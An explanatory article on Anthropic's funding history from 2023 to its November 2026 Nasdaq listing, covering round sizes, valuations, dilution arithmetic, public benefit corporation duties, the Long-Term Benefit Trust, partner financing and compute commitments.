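# Anthropic's funding rounds and valuation, 2023 to 2026

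## How Anthropic is owned and how a private company is priced

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops and sells access to Claude, a family of large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code). Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in January 2021. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president. In May 2023 Anthropic raised $450 million in its Series C round. In November 2026 it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, in an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

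Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a kind of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, including a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake in the company, elects some of those directors. So each sale of shares raises the question of who controls Anthropic as well as what it is worth.

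### Why training models takes so much capital

Most of the money goes on computing power, or "compute". Training a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and more computation has so far tended to produce more capable models. Running the finished model for customers takes additional chips. The developer has to buy this capacity, or commit to buying it, before knowing what the model will earn.

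In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure against revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. Sales then grew very fast, but the costs kept pace. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic's explanation is mainly that it rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. (It also booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme.)

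That price difference partly explains why Anthropic raises so much capital. Compute is cheaper for a company that commits years ahead, and suppliers have more reason to accept such a commitment from a customer with cash. Rijo reports that by early November 2026 Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Five weeks earlier, Dina (2026) had put the compute that Anthropic largely could not cancel at $518 billion in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The two totals may not count the same contracts, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how much Anthropic signed in those five weeks.

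The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On that reading, most of the investors' money has not gone to cover past losses and is available to pay future bills.

The early rounds were much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million Series A, which Anthropic (2021) announced in May 2021 to pay for "computationally-intensive research". Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B, which Anthropic meant to spend on large-scale experimental infrastructure. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the round to 29 April 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the exchange's shares in Anthropic.

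### What investors buy in a priced round

Private companies usually raise money in rounds, each labeled with a letter. In a priced round, the company creates new shares and sells them to investors at a negotiated price. The new shares are normally preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. Preferred stockholders typically have the right to get their money back before common stockholders if the company fails or is sold at a low price.

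The company and its investors negotiate a pre-money valuation, the value they agree the company has before the new money goes in. Dividing it by the number of existing shares gives the price per share, and dividing the new money by that price gives the number of new shares. Headlines usually give the post-money valuation, which is the pre-money valuation plus the new money.

Anthropic's Series E shows the arithmetic. In March 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion. Therefore:

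- pre-money valuation = $61.5 billion − $3.5 billion = $58 billion
- fraction of the company sold = $3.5 billion ÷ $61.5 billion ≈ 5.7%

The new investors' stake is $3.5 billion divided by $61.5 billion, or about 5.7%, because they own part of the enlarged company. Dividing by $58 billion leaves out the new shares and gives 6.0%. If Anthropic had one billion shares before the round (an invented number, for ease of counting), each would cost $58. The investors' $3.5 billion would buy about 60.3 million new shares, and the resulting 1,060.3 million shares, at $58 each, would be worth $61.5 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led the round, invested $1 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion, reaching $61.5 billion valuation*, and so got about 1.6% of the company.

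Everyone who already owned shares now owns a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. A holder with 10% before the Series E had 10% × (58 ÷ 61.5), or about 9.4%, afterwards. The stake's value on paper did not change, since 10% of $58 billion and 9.4% of $61.5 billion are both about $5.8 billion. Dilution compounds, so a second round of the same proportions would reduce the stake to about 8.9%. If each share carries a vote, the holder's share of the votes also falls.

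Investors in Anthropic's Series E paid $3.5 billion for 5.7% of the company. The $61.5 billion valuation comes from applying their price to the other 94.3%, which was not sold in the round. A public company's market capitalisation is calculated the same way, but buyers and sellers reset the share price throughout the trading day, and anyone who thinks it too high can sell. In a private round, a handful of investors agree on one price, which may then stand for months. Those investors are also, almost by definition, the ones who were keenest to buy. They buy preferred stock, so applying their price to common shares without the same protections probably overstates what the common shares would fetch.

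The price from an old funding round can also be far out of date. MPower Financing, a lender to international students, last raised equity in July 2021 at $15.50 a share, and that remained its only valuation for more than three years. When it ran short of cash around the start of 2025, two of its lenders offered a rescue that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25, about 85% lower. That may have been too low, since a desperate company gets a poor price. The figures come from *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the law firm Cooley's account of a court case over the rescue.

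### Convertible notes, tender offers and run-rate revenue

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. The dilution of other shareholders is easy to overlook until the loan converts. At MPower, conversion would have raised the two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

Convertible notes can also create a loss on paper when a company's share price rises. Suppose a $58 million note converts at $58 a share, which entitles its holder to one million shares. If the share price doubles to $116, those shares are worth $116 million, and a company that carries the note at its current value has to record a $58 million loss, although it has paid out no cash. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion in non-cash fair-value charges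 of this kind. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to the revaluing of notes as the stock went up. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

A tender offer is an organised sale in which staff or other holders sell existing shares at a set price. When outside investors buy the shares, the company issues no new ones, so existing holders are not diluted and the company raises no money for compute. When the company buys the shares itself, the tender offer is a buyback, and the company pays for them with its own cash.

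Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, as if the recent pace held steady for twelve months (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*). Anthropic reportedly takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds a month of subscription income multiplied by 12. This description comes from Reuters Breakingviews, as quoted by Willison (2026), and rests on one unnamed source.

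Run-rate revenue and actual revenue differ greatly for a company growing this quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave its run-rate revenue as more than $47 billion, but its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. The run-rate figure was still fair, as far as one can check, since second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion over four quarters. It reflects the pace of revenue in one month, and investors who base a valuation on it are betting that this pace will last.

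### What a PBC's directors must do

The directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider customers, staff or the public only so far as doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is still a for-profit company with stockholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing, gives its charter purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

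Delaware law sets no weights for this balancing. Under its safe harbour for directors, a director meets the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This low bar protects a board that gives up profit for safety and, as worded, equally protects one that leans towards profit.

Until July 2026 no court had ruled on what this means when control of a PBC changes hands. The first ruling came in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which some stockholders of MPower, a PBC, sued the directors who had approved its rescue, arguing that they had not looked hard enough for a better deal. In a conventional company the judge would have applied the *Revlon* standard, under which a board selling control must run a process reasonably designed to get the best price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that *Revlon* cannot apply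 to directors whose statutory duty is to balance, and dismissed the suit. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were disinterested, and had challenged only the search for a better price, without alleging that the board had failed to inform itself about the other two interests. Cook left open whether some looser form of heightened review might apply to PBCs. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the ruling as substantial protection for directors, but warns that PBC status is "not a free pass".

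In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate what being a public benefit corporation (PBC) could mean at Anthropic's size. Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of Twitter's worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could have refused. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. No listed PBC close to Anthropic's size has yet faced that test. Listed PBCs include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

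Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. The Delaware Code expressly excludes any duty of directors to the intended beneficiaries, so members of the public have no claim under these provisions. In a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares, which at the Series E price meant a holding of about $1.2 billion. Once a company lists, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is roughly one part in 750,000. The listing therefore allowed far more people to sue, although they would have to get past the same safe harbour. A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but its own board chooses the objectives and measures, and the report need not be public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

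### A stockholder with no financial stake

Anthropic argued in September 2023 that PBC status was not enough. That status lets directors weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic expected AI to bring very large harms and benefits to people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over these effects. Its directors would be allowed to consider those people but would have little incentive to do so. Because power over directors comes with stock, one remedy is to create a stockholder who wants something other than a return, which is roughly what the founders did.

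At the close of the Series C, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock. Only the Trust holds this stock, which lets it elect and remove at first one director and eventually a majority of the board. The Trust is a "purpose trust", so its trustees must pursue a purpose, in this case the same as Anthropic's, rather than serve named beneficiaries. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose their successors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic expected them to consider questions such as whether its leaders have an incentive to check a new model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it. It did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

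The public cannot enforce the Trust's terms, just as it cannot enforce the PBC duty. The company can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. All three were Anthropic's outside counsel and helped design the arrangement, so this is an insider's account. Critics such as AI Lab Watch, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, doubt that the Trust could do anything stockholders strongly opposed.

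Corporate law lets any company, whether or not it is a public benefit corporation, create classes of stock that separate a share's claim on the company's money from its vote. According to Anthropic's S-1, Class A and Class N stock have the same economic rights, but a Class A share has one vote and a Class N share generally has none. Most Class N holders are corporate partners, meaning investors that also supply Anthropic, distribute its products or buy from it. Class T stock has no economic rights but elects a majority of the board. The single Class F share, held by a company the co-founders own, also has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. An investor can therefore own a large part of Anthropic's value without having a vote on who runs it.

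## The announced fundraisings, from Series C to the stock market listing

Anthropic's announced rounds grew from $450 million in May 2023 to $65 billion in May 2026. The stock market listing that November raised more than all the rounds in the table combined.

| Step | Date | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investors | Run-rate revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series C | May 2023 | $450 million | Not announced; reportedly near $4.1 billion | Spark Capital | Not given |
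| SK Telecom investment | August 2023 | $100 million | Not announced | SK Telecom | Not given |
| Menlo round | Early 2024 | Reportedly about $750 million | Reportedly about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures | Not given |
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | About $1 billion (end of 2024) |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ | Over $5 billion |
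| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | $14 billion |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Over $47 billion |
| Listing | November 2026 | $119.5 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Public offering | $68 billion (third-quarter revenue × 4) |

### Series C and the two deals after it

Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, led the Series C. Anthropic also named Google, Sound Ventures, and the investment arms of the software companies Salesforce and Zoom as investors. *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), published by Spark's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, adds Menlo Ventures. Neither announcement gives the amount each investor put in. Salesforce Ventures invested again in the Series E.

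Anthropic gave no valuation for the Series C. Press reports put it near $4.1 billion, but it is unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether that figure includes the new money. The investors bought 9.9% of the company if the figure is pre-money ($450 million ÷ $4.55 billion), or 11.0% if it is post-money. Either way, Anthropic sold a larger share of the company in this round than in any other step in the table, and raised less money than in any other except the SK Telecom deal.

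SK Telecom, a South Korean mobile operator, announced a $100 million investment in August 2023, alongside an agreement to develop a language model for phone companies. It did not announce a valuation, but at close to the Series C price, $100 million would have bought about 2% of Anthropic.

Menlo Ventures' round in early 2024 is presumably the Series D, since Anthropic announced a Series C and a Series E but no Series D. On the reported terms, about $750 million at a valuation of about $18 billion, Menlo and its co-investors got roughly 4% of the company, and the valuation had roughly quadrupled in less than a year.

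These rounds supplied a small part of Anthropic's early money. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile by a private-market data service, puts total funding at $11 billion by the end of 2024. The rounds from Series A to the Menlo round, together with SK Telecom's money, total about $2 billion. Most of the rest came from corporate partners.

### Series E to Series H

Anthropic announced its valuations from the Series E onwards, which makes the later rounds much easier to compare. Its run-rate revenue was about $1 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation* (2026), a guide for traders from the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. The Series E valued the company at about 60 times that figure. The true multiple was probably somewhat lower, because the round came two months later and sales were growing quickly.

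Anthropic (2025) announced its $13 billion Series F on 2 September 2025. ICONIQ led the round, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads. The type of investor had changed since 2023, with BlackRock, Blackstone, a large Canadian pension fund and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC now taking part. Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of over $5 billion for August 2025.

Five months later GIC (2026) led the $30 billion Series G with the investment firm Coatue. Run-rate revenue had reached $14 billion, and Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* reports that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of it. UK Investor Magazine's *Anthropic raises $30 Billion funding at $380 billion valuation* notes that the round included portions of investments announced earlier, and The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*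 names Microsoft and Nvidia as participants building on existing partnerships. These accounts don't give the size of those portions, so $30 billion is an upper limit on the new commitments.

Anthropic said the $65 billion Series H it announced in May included $15 billion that "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud computing companies) had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. These earlier commitments made up 23% of the round, and the other $50 billion was new. Adding the full $65 billion to the earlier partnership announcements would therefore count $15 billion twice.

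The table below gives the share of the company sold in each fundraising, the step-up in valuation and, in the last column, the post-money valuation divided by run-rate revenue. The step-up is the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous post-money valuation. It excludes the cash investors have just put in, so it shows the change in what investors thought the existing company was worth.

| Step | Share of company sold | Step-up from previous valuation | Valuation ÷ run-rate revenue |
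| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series C | 10–11% | – | – |
| Menlo round | About 4% | About 4× | – |
| Series E | 5.7% | About 3× | About 60 |
| Series F | 7.1% | 2.8× | Under 37 |
| Series G | 7.9% | 1.9× | 27 |
| Series H | 6.7% | 2.4× | Under 21 |
| Listing | 7–8% | 1.4× | About 22 |

The Series H, for example, raised $65 billion at a headline valuation of $965 billion, so the pre-money valuation was $900 billion, or 2.4 times the Series G's $380 billion. Comparing the two headline figures gives 2.5 times, because it counts the cash the investors put in as growth in value.

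The rising valuation let Anthropic raise far more money without selling a larger share of the company each time. The Series H raised 144 times as much as the Series C for a percentage stake about two-thirds the size. But the dilution accumulated, so someone who held 10% after the Series E would have held about 7.4% after the listing, counting only the steps in the table. Shares issued to staff and to holders of convertible notes would have reduced that further. The 7.4% would have been worth about $111 billion at the listing price, compared with $6.2 billion for the original 10%.

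Existing investors set most of these prices. Of the four firms that led the Series H, Altimeter had invested in the Series F, and Dragoneer and Sequoia in the Series G. GIC was already a shareholder when it led the Series G. An existing investor has a reason to accept a higher price, because it raises the stated value of the shares it already holds. But these investors also knew the company better than a newcomer would and were putting in more money, so their role justifies only some caution about the $965 billion valuation. The stock market listing offered a better test of that valuation.

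### The listing

On 17 November 2026 Anthropic was planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day it priced 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). It sold 19% more shares than planned, at a price 6% above the top of the range, which raised the base offering from at most $64.4 billion to $81.3 billion. This was the largest stock market debut on record, ahead of SpaceX, which had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

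Press reports of the proceeds range from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion. All the figures are correct, but they count different sales:

- The base offering was 980 million shares × $83 = $81.3 billion.
- On top of this, seven companies bought 313.3 million Class N shares at the same price in a private placement, which adds $26.0 billion. This gives the $107.3 billion in The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).
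- The underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) had an option on 147 million more shares at $83. They used all of it, which adds $12.2 billion and gives $119.5 billion.

The last total comes from Anthropic's closing announcement of 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of it before fees. The other $2.0 billion went to existing shareholders who sold 23.6 million shares in the offering. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which summarises the final prospectus, identifies the sellers as the seven co-founders.

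Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) attributes the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price to Axios and describes it as fully diluted, which means that it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those under staff stock options. At $83 a share, that implies about 18 billion shares. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the stock closed its first day at just over $97. Despite the higher share price, Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower valuation. At $97 a share, $1.3 trillion implies only about 13.4 billion shares, so that figure probably leaves out shares not yet issued. On the fully diluted count, the first day's close valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

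Forge, a marketplace for private company shares, lists a Series H price of $589.01 in *Anthropic stock*, compared with the $83 the public paid in the listing. Dividing the Series H valuation of $965 billion by $589.01 gives about 1.6 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the later number after allowing for the shares sold in the listing. That fits a ten-for-one share split between May and November. If so, the Series H investors paid the equivalent of about $59 a share, and the public paid 41% more six months later.

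The final price was above the range of $70 to $78, but it was disappointing compared with October's expectations. The range implied a valuation of roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion, whereas in late October Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, had expected $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

The shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the debut, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reports that the shares touched $124.17 on the morning of 4 December and dropped back to $114.44 within about the first 15 minutes of trading. At $114.44, the fully diluted valuation is about $2.1 trillion.

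Even the low of $73.85 was about 25% above the Series H price, if the ten-for-one inference is right. This is decent evidence that the private investors had not overpaid by the standards of the public market. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic is worth, because the implied valuation moved by about $900 billion, nearly the whole Series H valuation, between a low and a high less than two weeks apart. The public offering also covered only about 6% of the fully diluted shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) places the rise from about $82 to above $110 around the stock's inclusion in a large-company index, so some of the buying came from funds that track the index and have to buy the stocks in it, whatever their view of the business.

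### Revenue growth against losses and compute commitments

The simplest defence of the valuations is that revenue grew faster. From the Series E to the Series H, the valuation grew about 16-fold, while run-rate revenue grew about 47-fold from the end of 2024. Investors therefore paid less per dollar of revenue in each successive round. At the Series E multiple of about 60 times revenue, the Series H would have valued Anthropic at about $2.8 trillion.

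The prospectus supported this argument more than many people expected. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital items, according to Tully. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes reports that the typical customer brought in about nine times as much revenue as a year earlier.

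One would also expect the multiple to fall as a company gets bigger, though, because its fastest growth is then behind it. Revenue rose by about 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that customers liked less and to strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter. The multiple stopped falling at the listing, so investors who bought at $83 got no more revenue for their money than those in the previous round.

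Anthropic is less profitable than its cash flow suggests. Its adjusted operating profit for the first half was $1.6 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that this excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Including those costs, the company made an operating loss. The adjusted margin then fell from 19% in the second quarter to 11% in the third. A $1.5 trillion valuation is about 200 times annual adjusted operating profit at the third quarter's rate.

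Some invented but plausible numbers show how much the valuation depends on growth. Suppose that investors are eventually willing to pay 30 times annual profit, and that Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit. A valuation of $1.5 trillion then requires $50 billion of profit on $200 billion of revenue, about three times the third quarter's pace. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would reach that level in under nine months. It would take almost three years at 10% a quarter and about nine years at 3%.

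Anthropic owes most of its contracted compute spending whether or not that growth comes. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has also begun to buy chips for some data centres instead of renting everything, so its capital spending will probably rise from $482 million per half-year. These commitments are sensible if demand keeps growing, but they could ruin the company if demand stalls.

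Anthropic's revenue also has weak points. Nolan reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of the year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Before the prospectus appeared, the data firm PitchBook (2026) warned that investors would keep demanding a risk discount unless Anthropic showed a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029.

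On balance, revenue growth accounts for the prices of the private rounds, at least up to the Series H. The $1.5 trillion valuation makes sense only if growth stays fast for some time and margins also widen.

### Share terms, earlier commitments and unaudited revenue

Anthropic's funding announcements give the amount raised, the valuation and a list of investors, but not the terms of the preferred stock. Those terms set how much its holders get back before common shareholders if the company is sold, how the stock converts into common shares, and which decisions its holders can block. Two rounds at the same headline valuation can be quite different deals if one gives investors stronger protections.

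It is also unclear from the announcements whether all investors in a round paid the same price. Forge lists $41.29 billion under the label "Series H-1", at $589.01 a share. The remaining $23.7 billion of the announced $65 billion presumably came in under other labels. Some of it may be the $15 billion that the cloud companies had promised earlier. If they had agreed on a lower price at that time, they received more shares for their money, and Anthropic sold more than 6.7% of the company in the Series H.

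Earlier commitments also make the announcements hard to add up. The amounts in the table from Series C to Series H total about $113 billion. Forge puts total funding at $118 billion, while Mowshowitz, working from the prospectus, puts it at $141 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from partner financing and convertible notes, which Anthropic did not announce as numbered rounds. A commitment of "up to" some amount also becomes cash only when the investor pays it.

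Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue itself, and no auditor approves the figure. Outsiders had no published accounts to compare it with until the prospectus came out in October 2026. By then, investors had put in more than $100 billion at prices based heavily on run-rate revenue. The figure also depends on how Anthropic counts sales through cloud marketplaces, because a company can record either the full price the customer pays or only what it receives after the marketplace takes its cut. In the Series H announcement, Anthropic gave its run-rate revenue as $47 billion but did not say which method it used.

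## Partner financing and sales of existing shares

Corporate partners supplied most of the money that Anthropic raised outside its numbered rounds. At first they mostly lent money through convertible notes, and later they bought non-voting preferred stock. Other investors bought existing shares from a bankrupt exchange and from staff, and none of that money went to Anthropic.

### What the partners invested

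Google reportedly invested about $300 million in Anthropic in early 2023. That October it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, and it added $1 billion in January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that court documents confirmed Google's stake was roughly 14%.

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and began with $1.25 billion, according to the deal database Kando. It invested the rest in March 2024 and promised another $4 billion that November. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Amazon's accounts, reports that Amazon invested $1.3 billion of the second commitment in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to invest $1.4 billion in the fourth. That leaves $1.3 billion for the first instalment, in late 2024. Amazon invested all $8 billion through convertible notes.

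In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). At the same time, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

The 2026 agreements were much larger. In March Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of preferred stock at a $350 billion valuation, the same pre-money valuation as the Series G. The financial news site Caproasia reports an announced total of $40 billion, with the other $30 billion subject to milestones. In April Amazon committed $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion later, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

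According to the prospectus, as reported in Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, up to $20 billion is still to come from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon, which is $10 billion and $5 billion less than announced. These differences add up to exactly the $15 billion of earlier commitments in the Series H, so both partners probably paid a second instalment through that round. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* puts Amazon's second-quarter purchases at $10 billion, which is consistent with this. The total is also consistent, since the numbered rounds, the partners' early money and the $15 billion they paid upfront in spring 2026 come to about $140 billion, close to the $141 billion that Mowshowitz counts. But Forge names Amazon and not Google among the main Series H investors, so Google's instalment is less certain.

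### Conditional tranches and ownership caps

Some of the promised investment comes in conditional tranches, which are portions that the investor pays only after an agreed event. Amazon's remaining money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can request Google's remaining money until December 2030 if it meets targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months and some conditions in its compute contracts with other companies. Anthropic says it has exceeded those revenue targets in the past. The chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as AMD's chips were delivered and put to use.

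If demand for Claude stalled, Anthropic could miss the revenue targets. Under these conditions, Google could then defer its funding when Anthropic most needed it, since the compute bills would still be due. An "up to" figure is therefore a poor guide to how much cash the company could draw on in a bad year.

Conditional money can also be counted twice, once when it is committed and again when it is paid. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, shows that nearly half of the $26 billion private placement at the listing was earlier commitments paid early. Google's $10 billion reduced its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion halved its remaining commitment. Anthropic gave up $12.5 billion of possible future funding and got the same amount immediately and without conditions.

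The agreements also cap ownership at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, although each investor can waive its own cap. Money that would take a partner over its cap stays in Anthropic as an interest-free note. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) describes the same mechanism in Google's purchase at the listing, in which Google would have received fewer shares and a "rollover note" for the remainder if the full $10 billion would have breached the threshold.

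### How much returns to the partners as compute spending

Anthropic has promised its partners far more than they have invested in it.

| Partner | Invested so far | Further financing after the listing | Anthropic's commitments to the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion, or $33 billion with the inferred Series H instalment | Up to $10 billion | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
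| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, plus shares bought at the listing | None disclosed | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Up to $42 billion, for rent only | $161.2 billion in equipment leases |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums for the three cloud companies and notes that Anthropic owes the $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay them the difference. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach.

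Critics often call such deals circular because a cloud company invests in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the investor's services. That was a fair description of Anthropic's early years. By the end of 2025, Amazon alone had invested more than Anthropic's compute bill for that year. But the later contracts are too large for partners' investments to cover. Anthropic owes Amazon about six dollars for every dollar Amazon has invested, so most of the payments must come from customers or other investors. The bigger concern now is that a fall in demand would hurt the partners both as shareholders and as suppliers.

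### Broadcom's notes for chip rent

Broadcom, which co-designs Google's TPU chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to finance part of the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract, which took effect on 31 March 2026. When a quarterly lease payment is due, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for the amount instead of paying. The notes can total up to $42 billion, and Anthropic cannot draw any of it in cash.

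Broadcom's notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A billion dollars of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Amazon's notes carry no interest, so its return comes from the right to convert them into shares. Broadcom earns interest on top of its rent and can also convert its notes into shares, but Anthropic blacked out several of the conversion prices in the published contracts.

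KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic could issue notes to Broadcom to cover about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its listing. It warned investors that certain defaults could make much of the lease due at once and limit its ability to pay with notes, so this financing could also shrink in a crisis.

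Other lenders finance the chips without lending to Anthropic. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's hardware and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the hardware's resale value, up to the amount of the senior debt. None of this counts as money Anthropic has raised, although Anthropic's rent payments will repay the lenders.

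### Why a rising share price produced an $80.7 billion loss

Most of the reported loss for the first half of 2026 comes from Amazon's notes. About $6.2 billion of them had not converted, because conversion would have taken Amazon over its 12% cap. The values in Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, imply that these notes would turn into about 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon was paying an average of about $3.37 a share. (All share prices from here on allow for the ten-for-one split, which Cape Fear Advisors date to September 2026.)

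Take a $337 slice of the notes, which converts into 100 shares:

- At the Series G price of $25.91, the 100 shares are worth $2,591.
- At the Series H price of $58.90, they are worth $5,890.
- Anthropic carries the notes at their current value, so it records a loss of $3,299 on the slice, although the most it could have to repay in cash is still $337.

The same price rise across 1.84 billion shares produces a loss of about $61 billion, while the full charge for the half-year was $72.4 billion. The rest presumably reflects the rise to the Series G price in the first weeks of the year, including on notes that have since converted.

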